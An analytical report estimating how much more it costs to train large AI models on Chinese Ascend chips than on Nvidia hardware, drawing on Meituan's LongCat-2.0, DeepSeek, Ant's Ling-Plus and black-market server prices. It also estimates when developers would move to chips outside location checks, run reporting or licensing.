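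Meituan may have avoided naming the chip for legal reasons, given the Commerce Department's 2025 warning about using Ascends. It has not published a cost, exact duration or failure count for LongCat-2.0, though it disclosed more about its previous model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says training on 20 trillion tokens took under 30 days with 98.48% availability, but it also calls the hardware only "accelerators". Tabbit and xyzlabs credit Meituan with cutting daily failures by more than 70%, and xyzlabs also reports a 1.5-fold rise in MFU. Cunningham attributes both improvements to Huawei and notes that no starting value is given for either.

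### Designing around weak memory

Memory was the main bottleneck. At 16 bytes per parameter, LongCat-2.0 needs about 26 terabytes, enough to fill 400 devices of 64 GB before counting any intermediate results. The cluster had over a hundred times that much memory in total, but each device could hold only a small part of the work. Meituan therefore spread the optimizer state over many devices and moved data off a device when its memory ran out. It also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. Recalculation adds arithmetic that MFU doesn't count as useful, so a shortage of memory lowers utilisation and raises the cost penalty.

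Meituan also changed the model. DeepSeek's sparse attention was the source of the slowest kernel in T-Rex. Meituan's version reads data in contiguous blocks and lets neighbouring layers share one index of the earlier tokens that matter. Meituan reports that the supernodes raised pre-training throughput by about 30%.

Another feature of LongCat-2.0 helps compensate for the chips' weak arithmetic but makes the memory problem worse. It is a table of 135 billion parameters that stores recurring patterns of up to five tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no calculation, but the table takes up memory, and Meituan had to invent an extra way of dividing it among the chips. According to Tabbit, Meituan also chose the table because about 97% of the other parameters were already idle for any given token, so adding more experts was no longer a good use of parameters.

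A developer using Nvidia's newest chips could have skipped much of this work. Most of it only has to be done once, though, and some of the methods are now public.

### How good the model is

On Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* places that score above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but below Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The lead over GPT-5.5 is under one point. The model did less well on third-party benchmarks, and Cunningham puts it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well short of the frontier.

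The model was also one of the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where it ran anonymously as "Owl Alpha". xyzlabs treats this ranking as the best evidence of the model's quality because developers were paying to use it. But Tabbit describes Owl Alpha as free, which makes its popularity much weaker evidence.

None of this shows that the chips made the model worse. Lower training compute is a likelier explanation, but only a partial one, because Cunningham estimates that the much stronger Kimi K3 used only 2.4 times as much. Meituan's team was formed only in 2023, and its data and methods may lag behind Moonshot's.

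### DeepSeek's failed run and the uncertainty about V4

The best-known failure came a year earlier. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The sources blamed instability, slow links between chips and inferior software.

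Nobody has published the size of that attempt or how far it got, so it can't be used to calculate a cost ratio. Such a ratio would also leave out the delay, since the trouble was the main reason R2 missed a launch planned for May, according to the Financial Times. For a laboratory that competes on release dates, the lost months might matter more than the wasted chip-hours.

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 optimised for Ascends. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* notes that V4-Pro, the larger version, is roughly the same size as LongCat-2.0. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training. According to Cunningham, Huawei's statement did not specify which stage of training.

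Pre-training on Ascends looks unlikely because DeepSeek trains in FP8, and the first Ascend to support it shipped only in early 2026, very late for a model released in April. Post-training is more plausible. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Ascends could serve its current users and also handle much of its post-training. T-Rex later showed that V4-Pro can be trained further on 910Cs.

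DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs, Cunningham writes. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account from practitioners at a Shanghai conference in July. They said frontier training relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that Chinese laboratories use through partners abroad, and one called Huawei's chips "less than H100". These laboratories employ some of the best engineers in China and have political reasons to prefer Huawei, so their use of Nvidia chips abroad suggests that they expect a penalty well above 1, although a shortage of Ascends would produce the same behaviour.

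### Ant's cheaper training

One published comparison, however, reports lower training costs on weaker hardware. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by a team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant pre-trained it on nine trillion tokens, using five kinds of hardware. It estimated the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on "a lower-specification hardware system". Taken at face value, that is a cost ratio of 0.8.

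Ant labels its devices only as A to E, but some can be identified from their specifications. In speed and memory, Device D matches an H100 or H800, Device C matches Nvidia's older A100, and Device E nearly matches the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Device A looks like an Ascend 910B. The last two columns below are calculated from Ant's figures.

| Device | Peak (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per PFLOPS-hour at peak | Share of peak implied by Ant's cost |
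|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 19 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 38 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 32 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 28 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 38 | 36% |

The last column shows what share of its peak speed each device would have to use, on its own, to bring the cost to 5.08 million yuan (6.35 million for D). Ant doesn't say which devices made up the cheaper system. Only A costs less than D per unit of peak speed, and it would need just 18% utilisation to explain the saving. But an A100, which is an Nvidia chip, would explain it equally well at 30%, so the figure of 0.8 may not be an Ascend figure.

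If it is, the result is evidence against a penalty above 1, at least for a Chinese company in early 2025 choosing between a 910B and an H100-class chip. Its weakness is that it depends on the price of the Nvidia chip, which export controls had made scarce in China. The two options would cost the same if device D cost 22 yuan an hour (about $3 at the time) instead of 27.5. At $2 an hour, the 910B option would cost about 1.5 times as much as the Nvidia one.

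The Nvidia chip is also old. At the prices used earlier, a B300 gives about 2.5 times as much BF16 arithmetic per dollar as an H100 did when new. If the B300 reached the same utilisation and hourly costs followed purchase prices, Ant's cost ratio would rise from 0.8 to 2. A company that can buy Nvidia's best chips would then pay roughly double to switch. A Chinese laboratory might pay nothing extra to use Ascends instead of licensed H200s, whose peak speed matches the H100's.

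Ant's estimate also appears to cover only machine time. Before moving Ling to a new platform, the team tested the basic operations one by one and they matched, but training still went differently on the two platforms. The team then had to align whole sections of the program, and found errors in how it split layers across devices, in some communication steps and in the part that sends tokens to experts. Each error looked negligible on its own, but over many training steps they changed the outcome.

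After the team fixed the problems, the choice of chip made almost no difference to the model's quality. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the version of Ling-Plus trained on device A scored 82.33 and the version trained on device D scored 82.52. The widest gap was on a 30-problem mathematics contest, where the device A version scored 33.33 and the device D version scored 26.67, a difference of two problems.

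At Ant's rate of 7 yuan per hour, Cunningham's 1.7 million accelerator-days for LongCat-2.0 would cost roughly 290 million yuan, or $43 million, excluding experiments and salaries. Ascend prices have risen since 2025, so the same run would cost more today.

### Other runs, and how large they were

| Model | Stage on Chinese chips | Reported scale | Main gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2 (China Telecom, 2024) | All training, by its developer's account | 115 billion parameters | Cost |
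| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | Pre-training | 135 billion parameters, 8,192 Ascends | Cost |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Pre-training | 718 billion parameters, about 6,000 Ascends | Cost |
| Ling-Plus (Ant, 2025) | Probably part of pre-training | 290 billion parameters | Chip names, and the share trained on each |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu, 2026) | All training, by its developer's account | Image model | Cost |
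| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Some training | Up to 1.6 trillion parameters | Which stage |
| T-Rex (2026) | Further training of V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters | No pre-training attempted |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | All training | 1.6 trillion parameters, 50,000 chips | Chip name, cost, exact duration |

Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, also covers two less prominent models, BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World. Shen wrote in mid-June that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat-2.0, which appeared two weeks later, would be a counterexample if it counts as a top model. MiniMax's December claims for M4 on the 950DT concern running the model and reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence of pre-training on domestic chips.

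LongCat-2.0 has the most parameters of any model in the table trained wholly on Chinese chips, but its training took no more computation than Pangu Ultra's did over a year earlier. Pangu Ultra used all 135 billion of its parameters on each of 13.2 trillion training tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for LongCat-2.0. Meituan's advance was to train at this scale as a customer rather than as the chip's maker, and with a model that is much harder to spread across a cluster.

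The largest training runs elsewhere are far bigger than LongCat-2.0's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50 times as much. No public run on Chinese chips has used close to the half a million Ascends needed to finish a run of that size in 100 days, or faced interruptions at close to the rate such a cluster would. LongCat-2.0 suggests that a run two or three times its size would be safe to attempt, but it is much weaker evidence about a run 50 times its size.

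### The runs nobody announces

Companies announce successes and seldom mention abandoned runs. DeepSeek's failure became public only through unnamed sources, and Meituan's statement that it needed no rollbacks covers only the run it finished. Chinese companies also have political reasons to advertise domestic chips and keep quiet about Nvidia ones. Ant may be an example. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), published half a year after the Ling-Plus paper, describes a trillion-parameter successor trained entirely in FP8. Device A doesn't support FP8, so Ant had probably moved this model to other hardware, perhaps Nvidia's.

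Unreported failures make training on Ascends look cheaper than it is. If one attempt in three failed, on average halfway through, developers would waste half a run for every two they finished, adding 25% to the cost of each finished run. Failures on Nvidia chips go unreported too, so the cost penalty should include only the difference between the two failure rates. That difference was probably large in 2025, but it has probably shrunk since, because Huawei's software has improved and Meituan's engineers have shown other developers which problems to expect.

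## The total penalty in money and in time

Since Meituan published no bill for LongCat-2.0, anyone who wants to know what a large run on Chinese chips costs has to calculate it from its parts. Written out in full for one chip over one year, the earlier formula becomes:

cost per useful FLOP = (hardware cost spread over its life + electricity + staff + repairs) ÷ (peak FLOP per year × MFU × goodput)

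The items in the numerator are added together, so a small one has a small effect on the total. If electricity is 6% of the total, doubling its price raises the total by 6%. The items in the denominator are multiplied together, so halving MFU doubles the cost, and halving goodput as well quadruples it.

The cost penalty, k, is the ratio of two such costs and has three factors:

k = (ratio of yearly costs) × (ratio of peak speeds) × (ratio of useful shares)

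A chip's useful share is its MFU times its goodput. The uncovered chip is in the numerator of the first ratio and the denominator of the other two, so k rises if the uncovered chip is slower or less efficient.

Some of these costs are easy to count twice. Time lost in a crash already lowers goodput, so only the repair bill belongs in the numerator. An hourly rental price already includes electricity. Cunningham's training ratio of eight or ten to one already accounts for peak speed, utilisation and failures, so multiplying it by a further allowance for bad software would count software problems twice.

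### A run the size of Kimi K3's

Cunningham projects that this run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. If an Ascend costs $20,000 and a GB300 costs $40,000, spread over four years, each Ascend costs $13.70 a day and each GB300 costs $27.40.

- Ascend 950DT: 50,000 chips × 49 days × $13.70 = $34 million
- GB300: 50,000 chips × 5 days × $27.40 = $7 million

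The penalty is a factor of 4.9, meaning that the training run costs 4.9 times as much on the Ascend. The chip costs half as much, but it has a fifth of the speed and puts about half as large a share of that speed to use (0.5 × 5 × 1.96 = 4.9). At the quoted price of $37,300, the Ascend run would cost $63 million and the penalty would rise to a factor of 9.1.

This method amortises the cost of the chips, counting only the part of their life that the run uses up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also estimates amortised costs. Amortising suits a company that keeps its chips busy before and after the run. A developer that bought a cluster for one secret run and had no later use for it would have to count the whole purchase price.

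Chips are only part of the hardware bill. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million, or $20,800 per chip. That is about $7,400 more than a bare 910C cost at the start of 2026. The earlier guess of $10,000 per Ascend for surrounding equipment therefore looks reasonable, as it leaves about $2,600 for the network between systems. ChinaTalk also estimates construction at $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in America.

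The table combines these figures with inputs from Epoch AI's model of a typical American data centre: electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh, equipment running at 71% of its rated power, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, and a yearly charge of 13% of the cost of the building. For China, the table uses an electricity price of 6 cents per kWh. The 950DT's power draw of 1.25 kW is a guess, and the GB300's 2 kW comes from the previous generation's rack.

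| Yearly cost per chip | 950DT in China | GB300 in America |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Servers and network | $2,500 | $4,400 |
| Building | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| Electricity | $500 | $1,200 |
| Total | $9,000 | $18,200 |

As a check, Epoch AI's own total of $8.5 million per megawatt a year comes to about $17,000 for a 2 kW chip.

The run now costs $60 million on Ascends and $12 million on GB300s. The penalty is still a factor of 4.9, because the extra items raise both costs by about 80%. For a company outside China that paid American prices for the building and power, the penalty would be a factor of 5.3.

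Data centre staff add little to the total cost. ChinaTalk estimates that employing 500 of them in China would cost $33 million over three years, on a site costing about $7 billion. Paying engineers to port the software can add much more to the penalty. If a year of porting costs $30 million, as in the invented example above, and the developer does only one run of this size, the penalty rises from 4.9 to 7.3. If the developer spreads that cost over five such runs, the penalty rises only to 5.3.

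### Low, central and high cases

The worked example uses the 950DT because Cunningham modelled that chip. But the definition requires the best uncovered chip, and the 950DT is the worst Ascend on price for pre-training. The useful-share ratio of 1.96 is also doubtful, because He and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 on two chips of each kind.

| Case | Chip and price | Yearly cost | Peak ratio | Useful-share ratio | Penalty |
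|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 910C at $16,400 | $8,400 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Central | 950PR at $11,900 | $7,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Worked example | 950DT at $20,000 | $9,000 | 5 | 1.96 | 4.9 |
| High | 950DT at $37,300 | $13,300 | 5 | 1.96 | 7.2 |

The central value of 1.5 for useful shares is a judgement. It lies between the two-chip test, which overstates the Ascends' performance, and Cunningham's estimate, which probably understates it.

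The low case assumes BF16 on both chips. With FP8 on the GB300, the 910C's penalty doubles to 3.2 and the 950PR becomes the better choice. The high case assumes the buyer pays the quoted price for new 950DTs because no other chips are available, which could happen once the foreign memory for 910Cs runs out.

These three penalties all use the GB300 as the alternative. For a Chinese laboratory licensed to buy the H200, the covered option is about 2.2 times as expensive per useful FLOP as the GB300, based on ChinaTalk's price of $450,000 for an eight-chip H200 server. That lowers the penalties to 0.7, 1.3 and 3.3. ChinaTalk warns that nobody knows what Chinese buyers will pay, but at a price near that one, the mandate would add little to the cost that export controls already impose.

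ChinaTalk's own totals for a 400 MW site lead to a similar result. Dividing the three-year cost by usable BF16 speed gives $54,000 per PFLOPS with CloudMatrix systems in China and $42,000 with GB200s in America, a ratio of 1.3. That calculation assumes a workload limited by memory bandwidth, which favors the Ascends. At peak speeds, the ratio is 1.7, close to the low case. Neither ratio accounts for the Ascends' worse software.

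### What moves the result most

Changing one assumption at a time in the central case, which starts from 2.9, gives:

| Change | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Cunningham's useful share for Ascends, Beam's for GB300s | 1.2 |
| Equal useful shares | 1.9 |
| Cunningham's useful shares for both chips | 3.8 |
| 950DT at the quoted price instead of the 950PR | 5.5 |
| 950PR as fast as the Atlas 350 card, not the data sheet | 3.7 |
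| $5,000 of surrounding equipment instead of $10,000 | 2.4 |
| Ascend lasts six years instead of four | 2.1 |
| Ascend lasts three years instead of four | 3.6 |
| Chinese electricity at half price | 2.8 |

The useful share is the most important input on both sides of the ratio. If the GB300s reached only the 14% or so that Reflection got with Beam, instead of the 44% that Cunningham's estimate implies, they would need 16 days for the K3-sized run. The Ascend estimate is just as uncertain. Cunningham's full range for the 950DT cluster is 33 to 146 days, or $23 million to $100 million in the chip-only calculation.

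The penalty of 1.2 in the first row compares a projection for one chip with a measurement on the other, so it is weak evidence. But it shows that a careful team using Ascends might spend little more than an inexperienced team using Nvidia's best chips.

The choice of Ascend chip has the next-largest effect on the penalty, and electricity has very little. Hardware lifetime strongly affects absolute costs. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. But lifetime cancels out of the penalty unless one chip outlasts the other. An Ascend owner who can't buy anything better may well keep old chips running for longer, which lowers the penalty.

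### The tenfold estimate of 2020

A much-cited earlier estimate is higher than any of these cases. In *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann added up the production and running costs of AI chips made on successive generations of manufacturing process. They concluded that using older chips raises overall costs at least tenfold. The companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives the same factor over a three-year life.

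Manufacturing had little to do with it. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the model's foundry prices:

| Process | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

Dividing the price per wafer by the price per chip gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm. Newer wafers cost more but yield more chips, so the oldest chip in the table costs only 1.4 times as much as the newest. According to Khan and Mann, the rest of the tenfold gap came from energy, because older transistors use more power for the same work.

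Energy could dominate costs in Khan and Mann's model because it priced chips at a few hundred dollars, roughly what a foundry charges. Buyers today pay tens of thousands of dollars per chip, mostly for memory and the designer's margin, so electricity is only 6% or 8% of the yearly cost. If the Chinese state supplied Ascends at cost, chip prices would be closer to those in the model, and electricity would be a much larger share of the total.

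The factor of ten also never applied to a chip like the Ascend, because the companion brief counts every process of 16 nm or finer as state of the art, including the 7 nm class that SMIC uses. The foundry table shows no cost disadvantage for 7 nm relative to 5 nm, although it assumes TSMC's yields. The brief also forecast that concerted controls could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade, and that forecast has held up poorly.

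CNAS, a Washington think tank, later reached a similar number using a different method. It expected developers using older, export-compliant chips to face a roughly tenfold penalty by 2027 because they would miss each year's hardware gains. That forecast fits developers who can't upgrade their chips better than it fits Huawei's customers, because Huawei's chips also improve.

### A run twenty times as large

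Scaling the example up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies every cost by 21. The run costs about $260 million on GB300s. The same run on uncovered chips costs $420 million in the low case, $750 million in the central case and $1.9 billion in the high case.

Proportional scaling favors the Ascends, because nobody has run them at this size and interruptions become more frequent as chips are added. If goodput fell from 75% to 40% on the Ascends and stayed the same on the GB300s, the central estimate of the penalty would rise from 2.9 to 5.4. Goodput on the GB300s would also fall, so the true effect should be smaller.

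The developer also has to buy the cluster up front. To finish in 100 days under Cunningham's assumptions, it needs 515,000 to 965,000 Ascend 950s. If these are 950PRs, they and their equipment would cost $11 billion to $21 billion. Most of that is recoverable if the chips are later used for other work.

### The programme penalty

A developer also pays researchers, buys data and rents offices, and none of that costs more because the chips are Chinese. If computation makes up a share s of the budget for a model, then

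programme penalty = 1 + s(k − 1)

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts accelerator hardware at half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff at a quarter to half. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies allows a more direct estimate. The last column leaves out computing used to serve customers, which isn't part of developing a model.

| Company and period | R&D computing, share of all expenses | Share without customer computing |
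|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 59% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 45% | 51% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), first half of 2025 | 59% | 60% |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's projections. With s at 0.55, the programme penalty is 1.3 in the low case, 2.0 in the central case and 4.4 in the high case.

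That assumes the whole programme moves to uncovered chips and incurs the pre-training penalty throughout. Neither has to be true. Generating rollouts depends on memory bandwidth, and with servers, building and power included, the 910C costs only about 1.15 times as much as a GB300 per unit of bandwidth. If half the computing budget goes to such work, the average k falls from 2.9 to 2.0 and the programme penalty falls to about 1.6.

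A developer could also move only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared companies' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, but the results are broadly consistent with Cunningham's figure of a fifth or less.

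Moving only the final run raises the budget by s × f × (k − 1), where f is that run's share. In the central case, the increase is 10% at OpenAI's share, 14% at Z.ai's and 22% at MiniMax's. In the high case, it ranges from about a third to just under three quarters. A developer that wants to hide one training run, and doesn't mind a regulator knowing where its other chips are, therefore faces a far smaller penalty than the hardware comparison suggests.

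In practice, a laboratory would pay somewhat more than this. Ant's trouble in moving Ling between platforms suggests the laboratory would have to repeat some experiments on Ascends before trusting them with the final run. It would also have to pay for porting.

### Converting the penalty into delay

A developer that won't pay the penalty can wait until training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen by gᵗ. Setting that equal to k gives

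delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The formula uses k rather than the programme penalty because waiting lowers the cost of computation but does not change salaries. The budget returns to its original level only when the cost of computation has fallen by the full factor of k.

CNAS estimates that the cost of training to a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, so g is about 4. Separate figures for hardware and algorithms give nearly the same result. According to Epoch AI, AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI finding that better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 2.8 gives 4.2.

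A developer confined to Ascend chips can still use published algorithms, since they work on any chip, but it may not get the hardware gains. Ascend prices rose in 2026. If Ascend performance per dollar does not improve, g for that developer is only 2.8.

| Case | Penalty | Delay if g is 4 | Delay if g is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Central | 2.9 | 9 months | 12 months |
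| High | 7.2 | 17 months | 23 months |

The speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of five to 14 months. With no hardware gains, this gives a central delay of eight to 21 months. *Sovereign by necessity* says that "a determined state can always build last year's model", which roughly matches the central case.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of getting a given benchmark score from finished models falls about 13-fold a year. Using this much larger figure for g would cut the central delay to five months, but that price can fall without training becoming any cheaper, for example when a company improves its serving software or trains a small model on a large one's output. Developers even spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

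Slower clusters also make the training run longer, but a developer can shorten it by using more chips. With 50,000 chips of either kind, the K3-sized run takes 44 days longer on Ascends. Cunningham calculates that 81,000 Ascends would finish it in 30 days and 27,000 in 90. Both schedules use the same number of chip-days, so in theory the faster one costs no more, provided the developer can get the chips and the larger cluster is no less reliable.

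Adding the full penalty in money to the full delay in the table would count the same disadvantage twice. A laboratory that pays 2.9 times as much can start now, and it loses the extra weeks of the run plus the time needed to port the software. A laboratory that keeps to its original budget waits nine to 12 months for costs to fall, but it can port the software during that time.

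## How large a penalty would deter a developer

Whether a cost penalty of 2.9 keeps a developer on covered chips depends on what the mechanism would do to that developer. A company with nothing to hide loses almost nothing to a location check and has no reason to pay even 5% more to avoid one. A company might pay ten times as much if a regulator would otherwise stop its most valuable training run.

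### The break-even penalty

A developer gains by moving to uncovered chips when

loss from the mechanism > extra expense + value of lost time

The loss from the mechanism is what the developer expects to lose by staying on covered chips, where the mechanism could block, delay or expose its training. Losses are weighted by their probability, so a 25% chance of losing $200 million counts as $50 million. The extra expense is the programme penalty minus 1, multiplied by the budget for the model. Lost time includes porting the software and a slower training run, but not the months of waiting for costs to fall, because a developer that pays the penalty doesn't wait.

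The break-even penalty is the programme penalty at which the two sides are equal:

break-even penalty = 1 + (loss from the mechanism − value of lost time) ÷ budget

A developer stays on covered chips if its actual programme penalty is higher than the formula's result. If the result is below 1, the developer stays even when uncovered chips cost the same. Because the formula divides by the budget, a developer would accept a larger penalty to keep the same secret on a cheap model than on an expensive one.

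### Three developers

In the three cases below, the training costs and penalties come from the estimates above, and the other dollar values are invented.

The first developer is a European company with a budget of $1 billion, whose chips carry a location check. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that regulators could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." Suppose that the company's share of this cost, plus the cost of answering false alarms, is $10 million, and that switching to Ascends would delay its model by a month, which would cost it $50 million. Its break-even penalty is then 1 + (10 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or 0.96. Every covered chip has the check, so the company could avoid it only by moving its whole programme, at a penalty of 1.3 even in the low case. The check would have to cost the company about $380 million before switching was worthwhile.

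The second developer has the same budget, but its chips report any large training run to a regulator. It expects the report to leak and shorten its lead over competitors by four months, a loss worth $200 million. It needs to move only its final run, which would cost $80 million on GB300s. In the central case, using Ascends adds $152 million and porting adds $30 million, for a programme penalty of 1.18. The break-even penalty, again allowing for a lost month, is slightly lower at 1.15, so the developer stays. In the low case, the programme penalty is 1.08 and the developer leaves.

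The regulator can change this result without affecting chip prices by handling reports more carefully. If the chance of a leak falls to 25%, the expected loss falls to $50 million and the break-even penalty falls to 1. Even in the low case, the developer then stays.

The third developer needs a licence for a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the regulator refuses. The run would have cost $1.3 billion on GB300s, as part of a $10 billion programme, and brought in $20 billion, so the refusal costs the developer $18.7 billion. Even if switching chips causes a delay worth $5 billion, the break-even penalty across the whole programme is 2.4, well above the programme penalty of 1.8 in the high case. Since only the final run would move, the cost penalty on that run would have to exceed 11.5 to deter the developer, even with the same delay. Khan and Mann estimated a tenfold penalty in 2020, which would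 be too small.

| | Location check | Report of large runs | Blocked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss from the mechanism | $10 million | $200 million | $18.7 billion |
| Value of lost time | $50 million | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Break-even penalty | 0.96 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| Programme penalty (low, central, high) | 1.3, 2.0, 4.4 | 1.08, 1.18, 1.53 | 1.08, 1.25, 1.81 |
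| Result | Stays | Leaves only in the low case | Leaves if it can get the chips |

Supply is a bigger obstacle to the third developer than price. Finishing its run in 100 days would take one and a half to nearly three times as many Ascends as Huawei will make in 2026. Taking a full year would reduce that to between 40% and 75% of the year's output. The owner could outbid every other customer, but an order that large would probably need approval from both Huawei and the Chinese government, and the run couldn't go ahead if they refused.

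### What buyers pay for restricted Nvidia chips

No developer publishes its break-even penalty, but black-market prices give some idea of how buyers value the Ascend, because a Chinese company that pays extra for a smuggled Nvidia server could usually have ordered Huawei's chips instead.

The first two prices in the table come from a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The third comes from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The November prices come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

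| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Approximate cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 2.1 |
| Mid-2026 | $1.1 million | 2.2 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.5 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 6.6 |

The last column compares each server with a GB300 that an American company buys legally, assuming equal utilisation. At the April price, each of the server's eight chips costs $125,000, or about $31,000 a year over four years. Chinese building and electricity costs raise that to about $34,000 a year. The GB300 costs $18,200 a year and is 10% faster. Downing's headline calls the $2.8 million product a rack, but the price fits an eight-chip server much better.

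A buyer that paid twice the American cost for smuggled Nvidia servers in April presumably expected Ascends to cost at least twice as much for the same work. That fits the central estimate of 2.9 better than the low one of 1.6. The buyer's own estimate may have been higher than two, because smuggled servers have drawbacks that the price doesn't include. Nvidia refuses to service them, and The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions.

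The price of old hardware supports the same conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware, servers built on Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, have tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan. If such a server holds the usual eight chips, its buyer pays about as much per unit of BF16 speed as the buyer of a new Ascend 910C with its surrounding equipment, but gets a used machine that will probably wear out much sooner.

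### Why these prices are hard to interpret

All this assumes that the buyer could have bought an Ascend at close to the usual price, and in 2026 many could not. Tom's Hardware reports that output of the 950PR is too limited to meet demand. A company that can't get either chip legally will pay whatever computation is worth to it, so the premium is a poor measure of how the chips compare.

The November jump seems to reflect this kind of scarcity. On 19 November a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s and that rental prices at Asian data centres dipped. The B300 became easier to get outside China while sellers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price. Neither the B300 nor the Ascend had changed,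 so most of that premium must reflect the difficulty of getting a B300 into China. The highest figure is an asking price, which buyers may not have paid.

Many of these buyers also want the servers for running models rather than training them. Reuters' sources linked the rise to Chinese companies' demand for hardware that generates text cheaply. The B300's FP4 speed helps much more with generating text than with pre-training.

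Government pressure distorts the evidence from both Ascend and Nvidia sales. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* lists energy subsidies, large investments and mandatory deployments among the reasons for the growth of domestic chips, so a company that buys Ascends may be following orders. Chinese customs also blocked H200s that Washington had approved, so low H200 sales don't show a preference for Huawei. By September Nvidia had sent some AI chips to China, but only under tight controls, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

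Companies' choices are most informative when they go against pressure to use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware says that China had to withdraw its demands that companies train on domestic chips because those chips weren't a clear alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after its failed run, and Chinese laboratories still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the same split across the market. Companies seem to consider the penalty tolerable for running finished models but too high for pre-training, as the chips' memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed would suggest.

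### What happened when supply stopped

For years, Chinese companies could avoid the penalty by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A company in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules on where chips may go. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who told AFP in November that Chinese vendors still trained on Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of gaining access to such chips in Thailand.

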